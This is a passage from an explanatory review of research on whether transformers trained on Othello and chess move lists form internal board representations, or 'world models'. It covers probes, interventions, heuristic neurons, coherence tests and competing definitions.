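Training on random games did not solve the problem either. The same search made the network trained on 10 million random games fail 97% of the time. The Lichess network failed less often, even after random openings. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that the Lichess network seems more robust partly because it plays sensible moves, which lead the game back to familiar positions.

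They also conclude that in most of their networks, the board read by probes doesn't drive the moves. When White chose moves to make the probe as inaccurate as possible, the Lichess network failed in only about 6% of games, compared with 11% when White moved at random. Only 19% of the illegal moves it did make were legal on the board the probe had read. The network chose the rest even though they were illegal on that board too.

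However, these probes read the network's last layer, where it has largely finished choosing a move. Karvonen's own edits suggest that the choice of layer matters. In the smaller Chess-GPT, editing the fifth layer alone made 85.5% of moves legal on the altered board, while editing the eighth and last layer gave 42.5%, barely more than the 41.0% without any edit. The network may no longer use the board representation in the last layer, even though probes can still read it there. That would explain Balogh and Jelasity's result, which doesn't contradict the edits in the middle layers.

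Human games were enough for Chess-GPT to form a board representation that affects its moves, which answers the question left over from Othello. However, similar networks trained on human games did not follow the rules in every position that legal play can reach, which undercuts a stronger reading of Karvonen's conclusion.

Human games may contain most of the information a network needs to learn to track the board. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained networks on 10 million human games and gave them the correct position as the target after every move, which Chess-GPT never had. They counted a position as correct only if every square was right, along with details such as castling rights and move counters. The largest networks, with about 40 million parameters, got at least 99.95% of positions right in human games and between 96.6% and 99.0% in random games of the same length.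 In full-length random games, which run longer, the best network got only about 80% right. Part of that drop may come from move counters higher than any in training, but Balogh and Jelasity saw something similar in networks that predict moves, many of which became extremely unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the maximum length in their training data.

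## What critics say the board probes leave unproved

Most critics accept that Othello-GPT holds information about the board and uses it. They dispute how the network works out the board's state, whether its representation of the board is part of a coherent model of the game, and what "world model" should mean.

### Many local rules or one algorithm

If Othello-GPT first computes the board and then derives the legal moves from it, the board should be complete at an earlier layer than the moves. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues tested this by finding the first layer at which their linear probes read all 64 squares correctly and the first at which the top-ranked moves were exactly the legal ones. To rank the moves at each layer, they applied the network's last step, which turns activations into move scores, to that layer's activations. From about move 30, the legal moves were sometimes complete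 at an earlier layer than the board, and this happened more often as the game went on.

Requiring all 64 squares is strict, since many of them don't affect whether any move is legal. But the pattern remained when the team required only 90% of the squares, or only those that make each move legal. Late in the game, few squares are empty and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so the network may rely on simpler cues. The board still mattered in these positions, since editing the network's representation of it in 1,000 late positions left an average of 0.11 errors in the predicted moves, compared with 1.99 without an edit. Nanda's team suggests that the network has several circuits for legal moves, or that it makes a rough prediction in the early layers and refines it later using the board.

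In 2024, a group in Nanda's training programme studied how the network computes the board. Their best guess was that it uses a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single compact algorithm, though they couldn't rule out that it uses both. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a working note from the project, traces one of these heuristics to a neuron in the second layer. The neuron fires when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and the two squares below it, B4 and C4, are occupied. It then pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

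This is often right, because a disc on A4 can flip the discs below it to the colour of the player who has just moved, who is now the opponent. But the move may have flipped discs along a row or a diagonal instead. In seven of 50 sampled games, the neuron fired even though B4 or C4 belonged to the player to move. The probes still read the correct owner by the fifth layer at the latest. In six other games, B4 or C4 was empty and the neuron did not fire. The note attributes part of this to a first-layer neuron that suppresses the rule if nobody has played B4 yet. In the position where the author first noticed the rule, it explained only 20% to 25% of the shift in the network's reading of C4, so other rules must have contributed most of it.

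The group also studied how the model gets from the board to its moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, between 15 and 18 for each square. The group found 610 neurons that each detect a set of patterns for one move almost perfectly (F1 score above 0.99). Switching these neurons off had little effect. It lowered the probability of the move a neuron supports by an average of 1.5% in the middle layers and raised it by 15% in the last layer, so the neurons in the last layer seem to suppress moves. Small effects are expected if many neurons contribute to each prediction, but they are weak evidence that any one neuron matters.

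The rule about A4, like the other rules for working out who owns a disc, is only usually right, so "heuristic" fits it better than it fits the pattern detectors. Because any one of those patterns makes a move legal, a network that detects all of them is applying the actual rule, even if it does so one square at a time.

Such rules make sense for Othello-GPT because its eight layers are too few to update the board move by move, as a person would. At any layer, a transformer can use only what the layers below computed for earlier moves. If the board after move 29 is finished in layer 5, the computation for move 30 can first use it in layer 6, but the board after move 30 should itself be finished by then. Othello-GPT therefore has to work from partly computed information, and it could plausibly do so with rules that are usually right and others that correct them. So the heuristics may reflect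 the limits of the architecture more than the lack of a board model. They could still fail in unusual positions. Balogh and Jelasity, who found such failures in chess, cite the 2024 work as showing that Othello-GPT's world model is fragmented.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) replaced the manual search with decision trees. A decision tree predicts a value from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, here at most four, such as whether D1 is "theirs" or whether the last move flipped E2. The team fitted a tree to each neuron using 6,000 games. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation in activity.

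They then tested the rules by switching off the neurons that a given pattern should activate. On the 48 squares outside the central sixteen, the probability of the move fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 0.8% of positions where a different pattern did. The neurons seem to do what their trees describe. But even with the right neurons off, the probability stayed above a tenth of its original value in about two thirds of cases, so the network must have other ways to recognise the move.

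These trees take the state of the board as their input. The C0 neuron that Nanda found depends on an earlier computation of who owns D1 and E2. Trees that used the network's own probe readings instead of the true board did about as well. The local rules in layer 5 are therefore evidence that the network uses a board representation.

Singh's team cites work by Maar, also from 2025, that identified "flip" circuits, which carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones and do not follow local rules. The trees don't cover these circuits, and they fit fewer than half of the neurons in layer 5 well. The evidence suggests that the network combines local rules with other circuits, but how much each contributes to the final board is still unclear.

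### A readable board and a coherent model

A probe can read the board from a network that still handles the game inconsistently. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, proposed tests for this that use only a network's predictions. They treat the game as a finite automaton, a fixed set of states and a rule for which state follows each move. A network has recovered the automaton if it allows exactly the sequences of moves that the automaton allows.

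"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" uses a variant of Connect Four to show why a high rate of legal moves isn't enough to prove that a model tracks the board. Players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random still makes legal moves in more than 99% of states. Two different positions may allow the same moves for many turns, so the tests have to use longer sequences.

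The compression test takes two move lists that lead to the same board. It samples 30 continuations from the network after one list and checks whether the network also accepts them after the other, meaning it gives each move a probability above 1%. A single mismatch counts as failure. The distinction test takes two different boards and looks for continuations that are legal on one but not the other. Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the network makes.

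Vafa's team applied both tests to Kenneth Li's two networks. In a third test, they replaced some of each network's moves with other legal moves and checked whether it could still finish the game legally. The last column gives the share of games that stayed legal when each move had a 10% chance of being replaced at random.

| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal games with detours |
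|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 | not reported |
| Championship model | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Synthetic model | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |

The synthetic model passes the new tests nearly perfectly, and the championship model mostly fails them. In Li's original results, the championship model had already done much worse on both legal moves and probes, so Vafa's team overstates the contrast with existing measures when it says they had shown the two models performing similarly. The new tests show more clearly how those errors affect a whole game.

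The championship model's score of zero on compression may also exaggerate its failure. It learned from people who were trying to win, so it should give poor but legal moves a low probability. If a poor move gets 1.1% after one opening and 0.9% after another that reaches the same position, the pair fails because only one figure is above the test's 1% threshold, even though the model treats the two openings almost alike. The synthetic model learned from random play and spreads its probability evenly over the legal moves, which usually keeps them well above 1%. Balogh and Jelasity designed their own method partly to avoid such a threshold. But the championship model also does badly on the detour test, which doesn't use one. All of its games were legal without detours, but only 66% were when each move had a 1% chance of being replaced.

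Outside Othello, the same paper has a clearer case of a readable state without a coherent model. Vafa's team trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. For the network trained on random routes, a linear probe identified the current intersection 99% of the time, but the network passed the compression test for only half of the states. The team reconstructed a street map from the network's directions and found streets with impossible orientations. A correct map with random errors added at the same rate looked much closer to the real one. A good probe score therefore doesn't guarantee coherence, although the synthetic Othello model appears to have both.

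Vafa's team also cites a proof that shallow transformers can in principle imitate any finite automaton. A network with few layers is therefore not limited to heuristics, but the proof doesn't show that ordinary training on move lists would produce an exact solution for a game with as many positions as Othello.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what a trained network relies on when it has to learn something new. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on a small number of labelled positions. They then looked at how it labelled the rest, and repeated this with many different sets of labels. If the network organises positions by board, it should give the same label to two move lists that reach the same board, and it should often give different labels to different boards.

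The sequence models that Vafa and Chang's team trained on Othello tended to go wrong when two different boards had the same legal moves. They generalised more from the set of legal next moves than from the board itself. The team argues that ordinary probes would miss this, because many different descriptions of a position may be readable from the activations and a probe can't show which of them the network uses. The team found something similar in physics, where a transformer predicted the orbits of planets accurately but produced a nonsensical law of gravity when it was trained further to predict the forces on them.

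This objection is stronger against probes than against interventions. When Li's team edited a disc, the predicted moves changed to fit the new board, so the network must use more than a stored list of legal moves. Both results can be true of the same network. It was trained only to predict legal moves, so it could compute the board in order to find them, while further training could still build most easily on the legal moves themselves. In that case, the board representation would be real but of limited use for other tasks. Vafa and Chang's team did find that models that generalised more by the true state performed better on new tasks that depended on it.

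Even the synthetic model breaks the rules sometimes. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, had Othello-GPT generate 1,000 games by sampling each move from its predicted probabilities. In 885 of them, every move was legal. A first error in 11.5% of games over 58 generated moves works out at roughly 0.2% per move:

1 − 0.885^(1/58) ≈ 0.002

Cao's team reports an illegal-move rate about 20 times the 0.01% that Li's team reported, but Li's team counted only the network's top choice, while Cao's team sampled moves, which occasionally picks an illegal move that the network gives a small probability. Cao's team also gives a figure of about 7% by the end of the game. According to the paper's appendix, this is the accumulated probability of an illegal move over the game so far, not the share of late moves that are illegal.

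The team sorted illegal moves into three kinds: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without outflanking anything, and playing a move that only the opponent could make. They inserted such moves into games and trained linear probes on the resulting activations. One probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. A second probe, which also had to identify the kind of violation, was 78% accurate and did worst on occupied squares. This is surprising because occupancy is the easiest fact about the board to work out from a move list. However, the network never saw an illegal move in training, so training did not push it to represent this kind of mistake clearly.

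The activations also tend to change less than usual from one step to the next when a move is illegal. A detector based on this, which needs no labelled examples of illegal moves, ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time, or about 75% with a sparse autoencoder. None of this establishes that the network uses a representation of legality when it predicts moves. Cao's team leaves that question to future intervention experiments.

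### What the term "world model" requires

Whether any of these results count against a world model depends on how the term is defined. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), which discusses Vafa's work for economists, says there is "no consensus gold standard" for deciding whether a language model has one, and that different tests can give different answers.

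Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, tried to settle on one. Kenneth Li and Martin Wattenberg had both worked on the original Othello study. Their definition starts from a simplified state of the world, which in Othello is the board, and has four parts:

- A simple function, such as a linear probe, can recover this state from the network's activations.
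- No equally simple function can recover it from the input. Garg's baseline, which got only 80% of squares right, suggests that Othello meets this condition.
- No equally simple function can recover it from the output. Othello should meet this one too, because different boards can have the same legal moves.
- The state affects the output, which is what Li's interventions tested.

Only the first part of the definition describes a world model. The other parts set the conditions for calling it "learned", "emergent" and "causal", and they exclude some impressive-looking results. For example, simple counts of which words occur near each other contain a rough linear map of geography, so finding such a map inside a language model does not establish, under this definition, that the model learned it.

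Under this definition, whether a network has a world model depends on its internals, not on how well it performs. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of a program that perfectly predicts every position in noughts and crosses from a table of move sequences. They think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. They also argue that the debate is really about how these systems work and whether good performance will carry over to new situations.

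Li and his coauthors openly disagree with Vafa's 2024 approach, and a system can pass either standard while failing the other. A complete table of Othello games would pass Vafa's compression and distinction tests but would have no world model under Li's definition. The championship model fails those tests, but it might have an approximate world model under Li's definition, because nonlinear probes read about 91% of its squares correctly and editing its internal board representation changes its predictions.

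The paper's definition of a world model allows approximation and doesn't say how good it must be. The paper considers it reasonable to accept results that are well above chance but far from perfect. It also accepts that Othello-GPT uses "a variety of brittle heuristics" alongside its board representation, and that a world model may explain only part of what a network does. The bag-of-heuristics finding therefore doesn't contradict the paper's claim, but these allowances also make the claim easier to support, and the paper calls its own criteria relatively weak.

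The board probes also don't test whether a network can predict the effects of actions. A network can pass them by representing the current state, without working out what would happen if someone made a particular move. In reinforcement learning, where researchers train systems to act, a "world model" usually includes both abilities, because planning depends on predicting the results of actions. Lee found a direction for flipped discs, which shows that Othello-GPT represents what the last move changed. But neither the board probes nor the edits test whether it can simulate moves that nobody has made.

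Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, accepts that Othello-GPT has and uses a meaningful board representation, and asks what else follows from this. Wu imagines two systems with the same map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes. They give identical answers to every question about the map, including routes nobody has asked for before. Both then receive a full report of how places connect in a different environment. One draws a new map from it, while the other can only keep using the old one, a difference that no question about the first map would have revealed.

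Applied to Othello-GPT, the argument supports the claim that the network has acquired a representation of the board and uses it to predict moves, but not that the trained network could work out the rules of another game from examples. The training process learned the structure of Othello from examples, and the finished network no longer includes that process. Wu's main example is the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who in 2023 took Li's experiment as evidence that language models build world models and, to some extent, understand the world. Wu considers this fair if "understand" refers to the use of the board in prediction.
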